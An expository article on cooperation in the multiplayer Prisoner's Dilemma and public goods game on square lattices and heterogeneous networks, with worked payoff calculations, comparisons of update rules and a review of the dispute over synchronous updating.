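# Cooperation in the Multiplayer Prisoner's Dilemma on Square Lattices and on Heterogeneous Networks

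## The game, the networks and the simulation

The Prisoner's Dilemma is game theory's standard model of a conflict between private and common interest. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The multiplayer version extends this conflict to groups, such as herders sharing a pasture or households deciding whether to keep their waste out of a lake.

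Much of the research on the multiplayer game places the players on a network, where they meet only their neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, trace the field to 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May showed by computer simulation that cooperators can survive on a grid, although they would die out if everybody met everybody. This effect is called spatial reciprocity. In 2008 Francisco Santos and colleagues found that cooperation did even better when the group game was played on networks in which a few players have very many links. Whether cooperation does better on these networks, and by how much, depends on what a cooperator pays, how a player's earnings are added up and who copies whom. Papers often state these modelling choices in only a line or two.

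### The common pot

In the N-person Prisoner's Dilemma, which economists call the public goods game, G players form a group. Each player either cooperates by putting one unit into a common pot or defects by putting in nothing. The pot is multiplied by the synergy factor r, and all G members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. With n contributors the pot comes to r·n, so a defector earns r·n/G and a cooperator earns r·n/G − 1.

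Suppose m of the other members contribute. A player who joins them earns r(m + 1)/G − 1, and a player who holds back earns r·m/G. The difference is r/G − 1, and m has dropped out of it. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own earnings exactly when r is below G, whatever the others do. If everyone contributes, each earns r − 1, against 0 if nobody does, which is an improvement exactly when r is above 1. Both conditions together make the dilemma: 1 < r < G, the range that Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, also give. With G = 5 and r = 3 the earnings are:

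| Other members who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player contributes | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Player holds back | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Each unit contributed gives 0.6 to every one of the five players, including the contributor, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the group as a whole gains 2. The ratio r/G, here 0.6, is the contributor's return per unit and the natural measure for comparing groups of different sizes. Szabó and Hauert's *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* describes the version common in laboratories: four players start with $10 each and the pool doubles. If all contribute everything, each ends with $20, but a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in.

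The dilemma depends on how much a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating, which is 1 − r/G. This is different from the payoff gap between a defector and a cooperator in the same group, which is exactly 1 even when r is far above G, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator has contributed.

The philosophical literature has a more general definition. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports three conditions from Per Molander: everyone's earnings rise with the number of cooperators, defecting always pays the individual more, and the group's total rises with every additional cooperator. The common pot meets all three when 1 < r < G. (The encyclopedia asks for a multiplier above 2, but this comes from subtracting the contribution twice. A player who surrenders an endowment E to a full pot gets back r·E, which beats E as soon as r passes 1.)

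### Two meanings of "multiplayer"

In many papers on a "multiplayer" Prisoner's Dilemma, a player picks one action and plays it in a separate two-player game with each neighbour at once, with no shared pot. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) calls this the Broadcast model. Experiments with people mostly take this form. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2018) covers players on a grid who chose one action for games with eight neighbours. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) covers players who chose one action for games with four neighbours on a 25 × 25 grid, or with varying numbers of neighbours on a heterogeneous network.

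Four payoffs define the two-player game. A defector earns T against a cooperator and P against another defector, while a cooperator earns R against another cooperator and S against a defector. The payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S. Many papers use a simpler "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma in which P equals S. For example, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) sets R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, with b between 1 and 2, so b alone determines the temptation to defect.

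Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) compared the two meanings algebraically in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*. In a group of n players with k cooperators, where everyone plays everyone, a defector collects (T − P)k + P(n − 1) and a cooperator (R − S)(k − 1) + S(n − 1). This is a public goods game in which a cooperator and a defector may draw different benefits from each contribution. With the payoffs from their earlier experiment (T = 10, R = 7, P = S = 0), a defector earns 10 from each cooperating neighbour and a cooperator earns 7, so the temptation to defect is 3 per cooperating neighbour and grows as cooperation spreads. In the common pot it stays at 1 − r/G.

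The two games coincide when T − P equals R − S. The usual case is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays c to give the partner b. Five players who all play it with one another, with b = 0.6 and c = 0.1, earn exactly the figures in the table above. Setting b = r/3 and c = (1 − r/3)/2 likewise reproduces an ordinary three-player pot, which *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) gives as an example that no set of pairwise games can reproduce. The paper's general point does hold for pots whose value is not proportional to the contributions, for example when contributions below a threshold produce nothing. On a network, the pot and the pairwise game differ even when the pot's value is proportional to the contributions, because a pot brings together neighbours of the same player who have no link to each other.

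### Four networks

On the four-neighbour square lattice, each player occupies a cell of a grid and is linked to the players above, below, left and right. Modellers usually join opposite edges so that no player sits at a border. A player's neighbours are never linked to each other, so the clustering coefficient (the share of a player's pairs of neighbours that are linked) is zero. The lattice still has many short loops, because the players above and to the left of a player are also both linked to the player on the diagonal between them.

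A random regular network gives every player four links, as the lattice does, but places them at random. One way to build it is to give every player four loose ends and join the ends in random pairs, discarding any draw that links a player to itself or links two players twice. Short loops are rare in a large network of this type. It serves as a control because it changes who is linked to whom while keeping the number of links per player the same. Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, use the name "random regular" for Erdős–Rényi networks, in which every pair of players has the same chance of a link. Players in those networks vary in their number of neighbours, or degree, so the paper's results under that label do not describe the control.

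Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz devised the small-world network model. Players stand in a ring, each linked to the two nearest players on either side. The modeller then moves one end of each link to a random player with probability p. A few such shortcuts greatly reduce the number of steps between players while leaving most neighbourhoods intact. The unaltered ring has four links per player, like the square lattice, but its clustering coefficient is 0.5. Wang and Su approximate the coefficient after rewiring as 0.5 × (1 − p)³, which gives about 0.43 at p = 0.05, the value that Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) chose in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*. A paper that compares a small world with "the regular lattice" may well mean the ring, where conditions for cooperators differ from those on the square lattice because the ring has many triangles and the square lattice has none.

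In a scale-free network the number of players with k links falls off roughly as a power of k. Most players have few links and a small number, the hubs, have very many, so there is no typical degree. These networks are usually built by the method of Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, which adds one player at a time. Each new player links to m existing players, chosen with probability proportional to the links they already have, so players who gain links early tend to gain more. With m = 2 the average degree is about 4, as on a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, which is why the two are often compared. Peña and Rochat start from five players who are all linked to each other, which makes the average exactly 4. Every player has at least two links, and in a network of a thousand players the biggest hub has several dozen.

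### Overlapping groups

When modellers put the common-pot game on a network, they nearly always have every player host a pot for itself and all its neighbours. A player with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups, its own and one hosted by each neighbour, and uses the same action in all of them. On the square lattice, each player belongs to five groups of five and shares at least one pot with 12 others, eight of whom are not its neighbours.

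On an irregular network the groups differ in size as well as in number. Wang and Su work through a small case, a cooperator with three neighbours, one of whom is a defector with two. The cooperator belongs to four groups:

| Host of the group | Members | Contributors | Cooperator earns | With r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | 4 | 2 | 2r/4 − 1 | 0.5 |
| The defecting neighbour | 3 | 1 | r/3 − 1 | 0 |
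| A neighbour with four links | 5 | 3 | 3r/5 − 1 | 0.8 |
| A neighbour with two links | 3 | 2 | 2r/3 − 1 | 1.0 |

The cooperator's total is 2.1r − 4, or 2.3 at r = 3. The defector shares the first two of these groups and earns 1.5 and 1 in them, 1 more than the cooperator in each. Its third group contains no contributor and yields nothing, so its total is 2.5. The cooperator nearly catches up only because its other two groups contain more cooperators, which is a small example of spatial reciprocity.

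Whether the cooperator earns more depends on r and on how payoffs are counted. If each player's earnings are summed over its groups, the cooperator earns more when r exceeds 60/19, about 3.16. If that sum is divided by the player's number of groups, as Wang and Su do in this example, r must exceed 360/89, about 4.04. Most papers have a cooperator contribute one unit to every group it joins; the alternative is a fixed total contribution per person, split among the groups.

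Once group sizes vary, r/G no longer describes the dilemma with a single number. Authors commonly divide r by the average group size instead, which allows comparison with the lattice but hides the differences between groups. For example, suppose a player has two links, both to hubs with 29 neighbours each. The player's own group has three members, so at r = 4 each unit contributed there returns 1.33 to the player, who gains by contributing to that group. In each hub's group, a unit returns only 0.13. Across all three groups, the player contributes 3 units and gets back 1.6. Contributing to all three would benefit this player only if r were above 7.5, although the average group on the network has only five members.

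### One step of the simulation

A typical run starts with half the players cooperating, in random positions. The computer then repeats a short routine:

1. Pick a player x at random.
2. Pick one of x's neighbours, y, at random.
3. Work out what x and y each earn from all their groups, given everyone's current action.
4. Let x take over y's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(y's earnings − x's earnings)/K)).

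The formula in the last step is the Fermi function from physics, and K is the noise. In the example, the cooperator earns 2.3 and the defector 2.5. If K = 0.1, the cooperator switches with probability 0.88 when it compares itself with the defector, and the defector switches with probability 0.12 when it compares itself with the cooperator. At K = 1, these probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. As K grows, the probability of copying approaches one half regardless of earnings. As K approaches zero, the player copies the neighbour it draws only if that neighbour earns more. Values of K are not always directly comparable between papers. Perc and colleagues multiply K by the group size inside the formula, so their K = 0.1 with groups of five equals K = 0.5 in the version above.

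One Monte Carlo step consists of as many of these steps as there are players, so each player gets one chance to change on average. Perc and colleagues recommend grids from 200 × 200 to 1600 × 1600 players and between ten thousand and a million Monte Carlo steps. On a small grid, cooperators can die out by chance, and cooperation then cannot return because nobody is left to copy it from.

Perc and colleagues also let the first player push its strategy onto the neighbour instead of copying the neighbour's. The two rules are equivalent on a lattice but not on a scale-free network, where a random neighbour is much more likely to be a hub than a random player is. Hubs are therefore copied very often when players copy their random neighbours, and are very often the ones that change strategy when players push.

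Other rules are also widely used, and most studies of hubs do not use the Fermi function. Manfredi and colleagues, and Peña and Rochat, both follow Santos's group in the payoff part of their rule. A player looks at one random neighbour, ignores it if it earns no more, and otherwise copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. All players update at the same time. Perc and colleagues warn that this synchronous updating can produce spurious results, especially when copying involves little randomness.

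Nowak and May's original rule involves almost no randomness. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a programming tutorial, rebuilds their model step by step. Each player on the grid plays the two-player game with its eight neighbours and with itself and adds up the earnings. Then all players simultaneously adopt the strategy of the highest earner among their neighbours and themselves, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10. If a cooperator earning 2.3 has a defecting neighbour earning 2.5 and a cooperating neighbour earning 2.6, and no other neighbour earns more, it is certain to remain a cooperator. Under the Fermi rule, it may draw the defector for comparison, and at K = 0.1 it will then probably switch to defection.

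Death-birth updating comes from the mathematical side of the field. A random player gives up its strategy, and its neighbours compete to fill the place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness, exp(β × earnings), where β is the strength of selection and equals 1/K. If β = 1 and the neighbours are a cooperator earning 2.3 and a defector earning 2.5, the cooperator fills the place with probability 0.45. The formula has the same form as the Fermi rule, which mathematicians call pairwise comparison, but the departing player's earnings play no part. The competitors are neighbours of the departing player, and on a square lattice they are never neighbours of each other. Wang and colleagues remark that this rule can produce results that the others do not.

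### The benchmark and the measures of success

Claims that a network helps cooperation are relative to a population without one. The standard benchmark is the well-mixed population, in which each player gets new partners at random from a very large population. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator expects r((G − 1)x + 1)/G − 1 and a defector r(G − 1)x/G. The difference is r/G − 1 again. The replicator equation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to its advantage in earnings, becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r/G − 1). From any mixed starting point, cooperators die out when r is below G and take over when r is above it, so the threshold for groups of five is r = 5.

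Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, make the stronger claim that cooperators cannot survive at all in a well-mixed population. Their calculation assumes that the cooperator and defector who compare earnings are in the same group, where the defector earns 1 more at any r. This assumption is consistent, but it makes every network look better than the usual benchmark does.

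Simulation papers mostly report the share of cooperators after a run has settled down. Takiguchi and Nemoto sort outcomes into three phases: all cooperators, all defectors, and a lasting mixture. Varying r gives two thresholds, the r at which cooperators first survive and the higher one at which defectors disappear. "The critical r" usually means the first, and it can be divided by G to compare it with the benchmark of 1. Szabó and Hauert found that cooperators survive on the square lattice from r = 4.526, or r/G of about 0.91. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) gives r = 3.75, or r/G = 0.75, for random regular networks with four links per player. The difference between these figures does not measure the effect of random links, because Szabó and Hauert simplified the game by counting only the group centred on each player and included a small cost for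 switching strategy.

The average share of cooperators can also mislead on networks with hubs. Peña and Rochat found that when all players join equally many groups, a cooperation level of one half mostly means that cooperators and defectors coexist in every run. When some players join far more groups than others, nearly every run ends in all cooperators or all defectors, and a level of one half means that cooperators took over in half of the runs and defectors in the other half.

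Mathematicians instead place a single cooperator at random among N − 1 defectors and ask how likely its imitators are to take over the whole population. If earnings had no influence on copying, this probability would be 1/N on any network, averaged over starting positions, so selection is said to favour cooperation if the probability exceeds 1/N. The exact results hold under weak selection, the limit in which β is close to zero and earnings barely affect the choice of whom to copy. Wang and colleagues illustrate why the limit matters with two-player games (T = 1.7, R = 1, P = S = 0) on a 100 × 100 lattice under death-birth updating. At β = 0.01 the population drifts quickly to one uniform state, whereas at β = 0.1 cooperators and defectors persist together, and the takeover probability is no longer the natural measure. The 1/N threshold is also low, since in a population of 100 a takeover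 probability of 1.1 per cent counts as favouring cooperation, though 98.9 per cent of lone cooperators still fail to take over.

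## Cooperator clusters on the square lattice

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, so the defectors' advantage in each game gives them higher total payoffs. On a grid, cooperators and defectors soon have different partners. Spatial reciprocity is the support that cooperators get from this difference, and Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, explains it by the survival of cooperators in clusters. Despite the name, players in these models do not return or remember favours. Cooperators cooperate with everybody, and they receive cooperation because of who their neighbours are.

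Players copy only their neighbours, so strategies spread from cell to cell and form patches, even from a random start. Cooperators inside a patch earn the full reward from every neighbour, while defectors deep inside a patch of defectors earn almost nothing. Strategies change only at the borders between patches, because players elsewhere have no neighbours with a different strategy to copy. A defector at the border exploits the cooperators it touches but earns nothing from the defectors behind it. The cooperator facing it loses out in that game but earns rewards from the cooperators behind it. If the cooperator earns more in total, the defector copies it and the cooperators' patch grows.

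The sums are simplest when players play separate two-player games with each neighbour. (A shared pot also brings in players two cells away, which changes them.)

### A worked example

Take the four-neighbour lattice and the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0. Players update by Nowak and May's rule, all copying the highest earner in their neighbourhood at the same time. Earnings depend only on how many cooperating neighbours a player has:

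| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Defector earns | 0 | b | 2b | 3b | 4b |
| Defector earns at b = 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

With equal numbers of cooperating neighbours the defector always earns more. A cooperator can win a comparison only by having more of them.

A single defector in a grid of cooperators earns 4b. Its four neighbours each have three cooperating partners and earn 3, and the cooperators further out earn 4. Since 4b is more than 4 for any b above 1, all four neighbours copy the defector, and the next round starts with five defectors in a plus shape.

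That expansion lowers the defectors' payoffs. The central defector now has only defectors around it and earns 0, and each arm of the plus touches three cooperators and earns 3b. The cooperators next to the plus earn only 2 or 3, but each has a cooperating neighbour on its far side that earns 4, so they compare 3b with 4. If b is below 4/3, they remain cooperators. The arms also remain defectors, because 3b exceeds the 2 or 3 earned by the cooperators they touch, so the plus never changes. If b is above 4/3, all eight cooperators around the plus switch, which makes a diamond of 13 defectors and, a round later, one of 25. The tips of the diamond keep advancing after that, because a tip touches three cooperators and earns 3b, more than any cooperator can.

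On a grid of defectors, a lone cooperator earns 0 and disappears at once. Two adjacent cooperators each earn 1, while the defectors around them earn b, so the pair also disappears. But in a two-by-two block, each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, while each of the eight defectors along the sides touches one cooperator and earns b. If b is below 2, all eight become cooperators. The block is then a four-by-four square without its corners, and in the next round it gains two more cells on each side.

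The missing corners lead to another threshold, at b = 3/2. A defector in one of these corners touches two cooperators and earns 2b. The cooperators beside it earn 2 at first, so it remains a defector. Once the sides have moved forward, those cooperators earn 3, and cooperators take the corner if b is below 3/2. If b is above 3/2, defectors keep the corners and cooperators can expand only along rows and columns, which according to Nowak produces a rectangular "railway" network.

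When b is between 4/3 and 2, a lone defector spreads in a population of cooperators, and a small block of cooperators spreads in a population of defectors.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein derived the border conditions for general payoffs. With the payoffs used here, their inequalities reduce to the same three numbers, 4/3, 3/2 and 2. In their simulations on a 40 × 40 grid, cooperators became the majority under conditions corresponding to b < 4/3, almost regardless of their initial number, with defectors in narrow strips between them. In the range corresponding to 4/3 < b < 3/2, clusters of cooperators kept growing, breaking apart and growing again, and cooperators were on average a minority. Above that range, cooperators survived only in small clusters.

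These results are sensitive to P, the payoff when both players defect, which the weak version of the game sets to zero. If P is positive, defectors behind the border earn payoffs from each other. With the textbook payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, Schweitzer and colleagues find that the game lies exactly on the boundary between a regime where cooperators survive in small clusters and one where they last only behind a perfectly straight border. In the second regime, defectors take over from a random start.

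### Nowak and May's result and the dispute over synchronous updating

In Nowak and May's 1992 model, each player has eight neighbours instead of four and also plays against itself, which adds 1 to a cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's. Their best-known run starts with 90 per cent cooperators and b = 1.85. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that in this run the two strategies coexist in clusters that expand, collide and fragment, and that the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 from most starting positions.

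Neither side wins at b = 1.85 because cooperators advance along straight borders while defectors advance at the corners of defector squares. Along a straight border, each defector touches three cooperators and earns 5.55, while the cooperator opposite earns 6 from its five cooperating neighbours and itself. A defector at the corner of a square touches five cooperators and earns 9.25, more than the 9 that a cooperator earns with no defectors around it. Both advances occur only when b lies between 9/5 and 2.

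Nowak's book chapter repeats the analysis for players who don't play against themselves. The window is then lower and narrower. Inside it, the population settles at about 30 per cent cooperators from most starting positions. Below the window only cooperator clusters can keep growing, and above it only defector clusters can.

| Neighbours | Game against oneself | Defector clusters can keep growing if b is above | Cooperator clusters can keep growing if b is below |
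|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 4/3 | 2 |
| 8 | no | 8/5 | 5/3 |
| 8 | yes | 9/5 | 2 |

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance argued that the coexistence resulted from simultaneous updating. Nowak and May's players all revise their strategies at the same instant, but few natural or social systems have anything that would synchronise their members in this way. Huberman and Glance reran the model on a 99 × 99 grid with a single defector in the middle. Simultaneous updating reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical patterns. They then let at most one player update at a time, keeping the rule that a player copies the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. All players were defecting within about a hundred generations, and they report that this happened whenever the grid initially contained at least one defector.

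The straight border shows why. Suppose b = 1.85 and one defector on the border switches to cooperation before the others do. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three and earn 7.4, while the highest-earning cooperators next to the newcomer earn 7. The newcomer therefore goes back to defecting when its turn comes again, and its two defecting neighbours never switch. At this b, cooperators can move a straight border forward only if the whole row switches together, as it did when all sites updated at once. Defectors at corners can switch without this coordination.

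The result is different when the temptation b is below 7/4. The newcomer's neighbours then earn less than 7 and copy it, so the row fills up one player at a time and the cooperators advance even if players don't update simultaneously. The objection is therefore decisive for b between 9/5 and 2, the range that made the model famous, and much weaker below it. This is also roughly where the debate ended. Nowak and May, now with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied by adding randomness to the rules. They found that it destroyed the symmetrical patterns but that cooperators and defectors could still coexist. In 1996, Arijit Mukherji and colleagues added small errors to the original model, such as players sometimes failing to update or cooperators sometimes cheating, and cooperation collapsed for b between 9/5 and 2. Nowak's chapter gives an example at lower temptation. With one-at-a-time updating, eight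 neighbours, no game against oneself and b = 1.59, a three-by-three block of cooperators invades a world of defectors, growing into a patch with a ragged outline instead of a symmetrical one.

Huberman and Glance noted that real players may react to old information. When they updated players one at a time using delayed scores, cooperation returned, and its level rose with the length of the delay. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, Saif and Gade (2009) used an intermediate updating scheme and reported evidence of a first-order transition, in which the population jumps from one state to another instead of changing gradually.

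### Random updating with noise

Most later work on the lattice stopped updating all players at once and stopped having each player always copy its best-scoring neighbour. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), Szabó and Tőke updated players one at a time by the Fermi rule. Their introduction cites Huberman and Glance as evidence that the choice between discrete and continuous time does not matter, but Huberman and Glance found the opposite. As in Nowak and May's model, the payoffs were the same and each player also played against itself, but in Szabó and Tőke's main model each player had only four neighbours. The grids ranged from 200 × 200 to 1000 × 1000 players.

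They found that at K = 0.5 everybody ends up cooperating if b is below 1.2687, everybody defects if b is above 1.6644, and the two strategies coexist in between. With less noise, K = 0.1, cooperators survive up to b = 1.8472. At that noise level and b = 1.4, slightly more than half of the players cooperate. The long-run share of cooperators does not depend on the starting position, unlike in the synchronous model.

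Everybody cooperates at some values of b above 1, even though a lone defector earns more than anyone else on the grid. Szabó and Tőke explain this by what happens after a neighbour copies the defector. Each of the pair then touches only three cooperators and earns 3b, while the cooperators beside them earn 4, counting the game against themselves. If b is below 4/3, one of the two is soon likely to switch back. It may be the original defector, in which case the defecting cell has moved by one step. Through many such moves, small groups of defectors wander randomly over the grid. Groups that collide merge, and a group occasionally dies out through a chance imitation. If groups vanish faster than they split, the grid ends up without defectors. In the synchronous model the groups stay where they are, so they never meet.

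Near the upper threshold the roles reverse. Cooperators live in scattered colonies that drift, merge, divide and sometimes disappear, and above the threshold the colonies die out faster than they multiply. In both cases the density of the rarer strategy falls along the same curve as in directed percolation, a standard physical model of activity that spreads and dies out at random. Szabó and Tőke saw clear agreement at K = 0.5, but at K = 0.1 they could see it only at the upper threshold.

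Overall, randomness made it harder for cooperators to survive. In the version closest to Nowak and May's, where each player plays against its eight neighbours and itself, cooperators disappeared at some b below 1.4 at all three noise levels tested (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). They had lasted up to b = 2 when players simultaneously copied their best neighbour.

### How narrow the range becomes without self-play

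The thresholds of 1.66 and 1.85 depend heavily on each player's game against itself, which is hard to justify if the players represent separate people or animals. On a diagonal border, for example, each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and faces defectors who also have two. Without self-play, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 2b, so the cooperator earns less whenever b is above 1. With self-play, the cooperator earns 3, which is more than the defector earns as long as b is below 3/2.

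In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005), Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki removed self-play but kept the four neighbours, random updating and Fermi copying. Cooperators then survive only up to a temptation b slightly above 1. The limit is highest at a noise of about K = 0.32 and falls back to 1 when the noise either disappears or becomes very large. This narrow range is what people mean when they say that the square lattice gives cooperators little help in the pairwise game.

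Cooperators do better on a square lattice than on a line. On a line, a cooperator next to a defector has at most one cooperating neighbour, so it earns at most 1, while the defector earns at least b. Cooperators therefore always die out. On the lattice, a cooperator next to a defector can have three cooperating neighbours.

In the same paper, the usual approximation, which tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores larger patterns, wrongly predicts that the threshold rises towards b = 2 as noise goes to zero. In the simulations, the threshold goes to 1. Approximations that track blocks of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 players get the shape of the curve right, so the threshold depends heavily on the exact local arrangement of cooperators.

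The square lattice's lack of triangles also seems to matter. Szabó and colleagues tried two other regular patterns in which everyone has four neighbours. In the Kagome lattice, where triangles meet at their corners, cooperators survive up to b = 3/2 as noise goes to zero, and added noise only hurts them. The other pattern consists of groups of four mutually linked players, each with one link outside the group. It gave almost exactly the same results as the square lattice, although its clustering coefficient is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the Kagome lattice and zero for the square lattice. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that triangles help at low noise only if they overlap in a chain that runs through the whole network, so that cooperation can pass from one to the next. They had checked this on a handful of lattices and described some of those results as preliminary.

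### How much depends on the update rule

Each of these studies changed a few things at once. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, ran the comparison systematically. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T and S over a wide range, covering the Prisoner's Dilemma and several related games. They simulated 10,000 players for 10,000 time steps, with 100 runs per setting, on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours per player. The controls were random regular networks with the same number of links per player.

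Under the replicator rule, where a player copies a random neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's lead in earnings, the lattices had little effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two other rules with an element of chance gave similar results. When players copied their highest-earning neighbour, the lattices had a large effect, but only with six or eight neighbours. With four, the lattice did about as well as the random network under both this rule and the replicator rule. Roca and colleagues attribute this to triangles, which lattices with six or eight neighbours have and the four-neighbour lattice lacks, although they note that a high clustering coefficient does not help in the four-player groups just described.

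Their explanation is that when everybody copies the best neighbour, a straight cluster border advances by one cell in every step, so a few small blocks in the random starting position can settle the outcome for the whole grid. This does not carry over to rules that compare a player with one random neighbour. The reason is that the richest cooperators are in the interior of a cluster and have no defecting neighbours, so a defector never compares itself with them. Under best-neighbour copying they still protect the border, because a border cooperator compares itself with them as well as with the defector in front, whereas under random comparison it may compare itself only with the defector.

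The choice of payoffs also matters. Nowak and May's payoffs, with S = P = 0 or nearly so, lie at the edge of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperators have the best chance. This edge borders Snowdrift, a game in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), the study that the review draws on, finds that over the whole range of payoffs, the benefit of lattices practically disappears for every rule except best-neighbour copying. *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009) reaches the same conclusion after testing players who choose their best reply instead of copying anyone.

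The difference in update rules also explains a surprising result from 2004, when Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice often reduces cooperation in Snowdrift, even though Snowdrift is the easier game for cooperators. They attributed this to the way clusters form in Snowdrift. Roca and colleagues point out that Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule, whereas Nowak and May used the best-neighbour rule. When both games run under the same rule on an eight-neighbour lattice, cooperation depends on the temptation T in much the same way. The lattice favours cooperators up to a T of about 1.7 with best-neighbour copying and about 1.15 with the replicator rule. This contradicts an earlier study by Hauert, which concluded that the effect of lattices barely depends on the update rule.

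### Why forming clusters is not enough

Many papers explain cooperation on a lattice only by saying that cooperators form clusters. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, tested this explanation on networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours and only the clustering coefficient varies. If compact clusters were all that mattered, cooperation should rise steadily with the coefficient. In their game, a cooperator earns 1 against a cooperator and 1 − t against a defector, while a defector earns t against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. All players simultaneously copy their most successful neighbour.

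When half the players started as cooperators, the ordered lattices ended up with more cooperation than fully random networks, but many of the curves in between went up and down. When only 10 per cent started as cooperators, some runs lost all cooperators, more often on the ordered networks than on the random ones. A second rule with an element of chance gave similar results. So a high clustering coefficient can help cooperators when they start out common and hurt them when they start out rare.

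The fate of small clusters explains part of this. On lattices with six or eight neighbours, a group of three cooperators always dies out, because at least one neighbouring defector touches two or three of them and earns more than any of them. An isolated square of four expands until it fills the lattice. If nothing else mattered, the chance that cooperators take over would be the chance that a random start contains at least one such square, about 1 − (1 − p⁴)^N when N players each cooperate with probability p. For p = 0.1 this is roughly 10 per cent with 1,000 players and 63 per cent with 10,000.

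The simulated success rates were lower than this formula predicts because other cooperators nearby can destroy the squares. The worked example on the four-neighbour lattice shows how this destruction begins. A defector beside a two-by-two block earns b and would copy a cooperator in the block, which earns 2. With one more cooperator on its other side, the defector earns 2b, and the block's cooperator copies it instead.

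The four-neighbour lattice is a milder case than the lattices with six or eight neighbours. Because it has no triangles, no defector can touch more than one cooperator in a row of three, and Kuperman and Risau-Gusman find that such a row can survive. In their game, if t is below 4/3, the row grows into a plus of five cooperators and stops there. Some of their runs on this lattice therefore ended with a few stable cooperators in a population of defectors. Cooperators took over the whole population about as often as on a random network with four links per player, so here too the grid's regular layout helped them little beyond giving them a small number of fixed neighbours.

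## Overlapping groups on the square lattice

In the two-player game on the square lattice, a cooperator gets support from only four neighbours, and cooperators survive only if the temptation to defect is slight. Shared pots help them much more than two-player games do. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (2021) reports that, in the two-player game, cooperators die out at a temptation of T = 1.0655, barely above the limit of 1 for a well-mixed population. In the common-pot game on the same lattice, they survive from r = 3.74, while cooperators in a well-mixed population need r = 5.

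Since a single standard pot is equivalent to a set of two-player games, the extra support must come from the overlap between pots.

### One pot as a set of two-player games

The three-player pot that Perc and colleagues treat as irreducible shows how the split works. Suppose that the three players have no pot, and each plays a separate two-player game with each of the other two, with these payoffs:

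T = r/3, R = (r − 1)/2, S = (r − 3)/6, P = 0

These are the earnings from the pot and from the two games:

| Contributors among the other two | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector, from the pot | 0 | r/3 | 2r/3 |
| Defector, from two games | 2P = 0 | T + P = r/3 | 2T = 2r/3 |
| Cooperator, from the pot | r/3 − 1 | 2r/3 − 1 | r − 1 |
| Cooperator, from two games | 2S = r/3 − 1 | R + S = 2r/3 − 1 | 2R = r − 1 |

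Every entry matches. The payoffs also satisfy T > R > P > S exactly when r is between 1 and 3, the range in which the pot is a dilemma.

The method works for any group size. A contributor gives r/G to each of the other members and loses 1 − r/G itself. Dividing this loss equally among its G − 1 games with the other members makes each one a donation game with benefit b = r/G and cost c = (G − r)/(G(G − 1)). Hauert and Szabó (2003) published this transformation in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, ten years before the review by Perc and colleagues, and from then on treated the two games as one.

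The split works only for proportional pots, because each additional cooperating partner in a set of two-player games raises a player's earnings by the same amount. Suppose a three-player pot produces nothing unless at least two players contribute. A defector then earns 0 with no contributing partner, 0 with one and 2r/3 with two. Matching the first two earnings with two-player games requires P = 0 and T = 0, so 2T cannot equal 2r/3. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) accordingly limits the claim of irreducibility to non-linear games.

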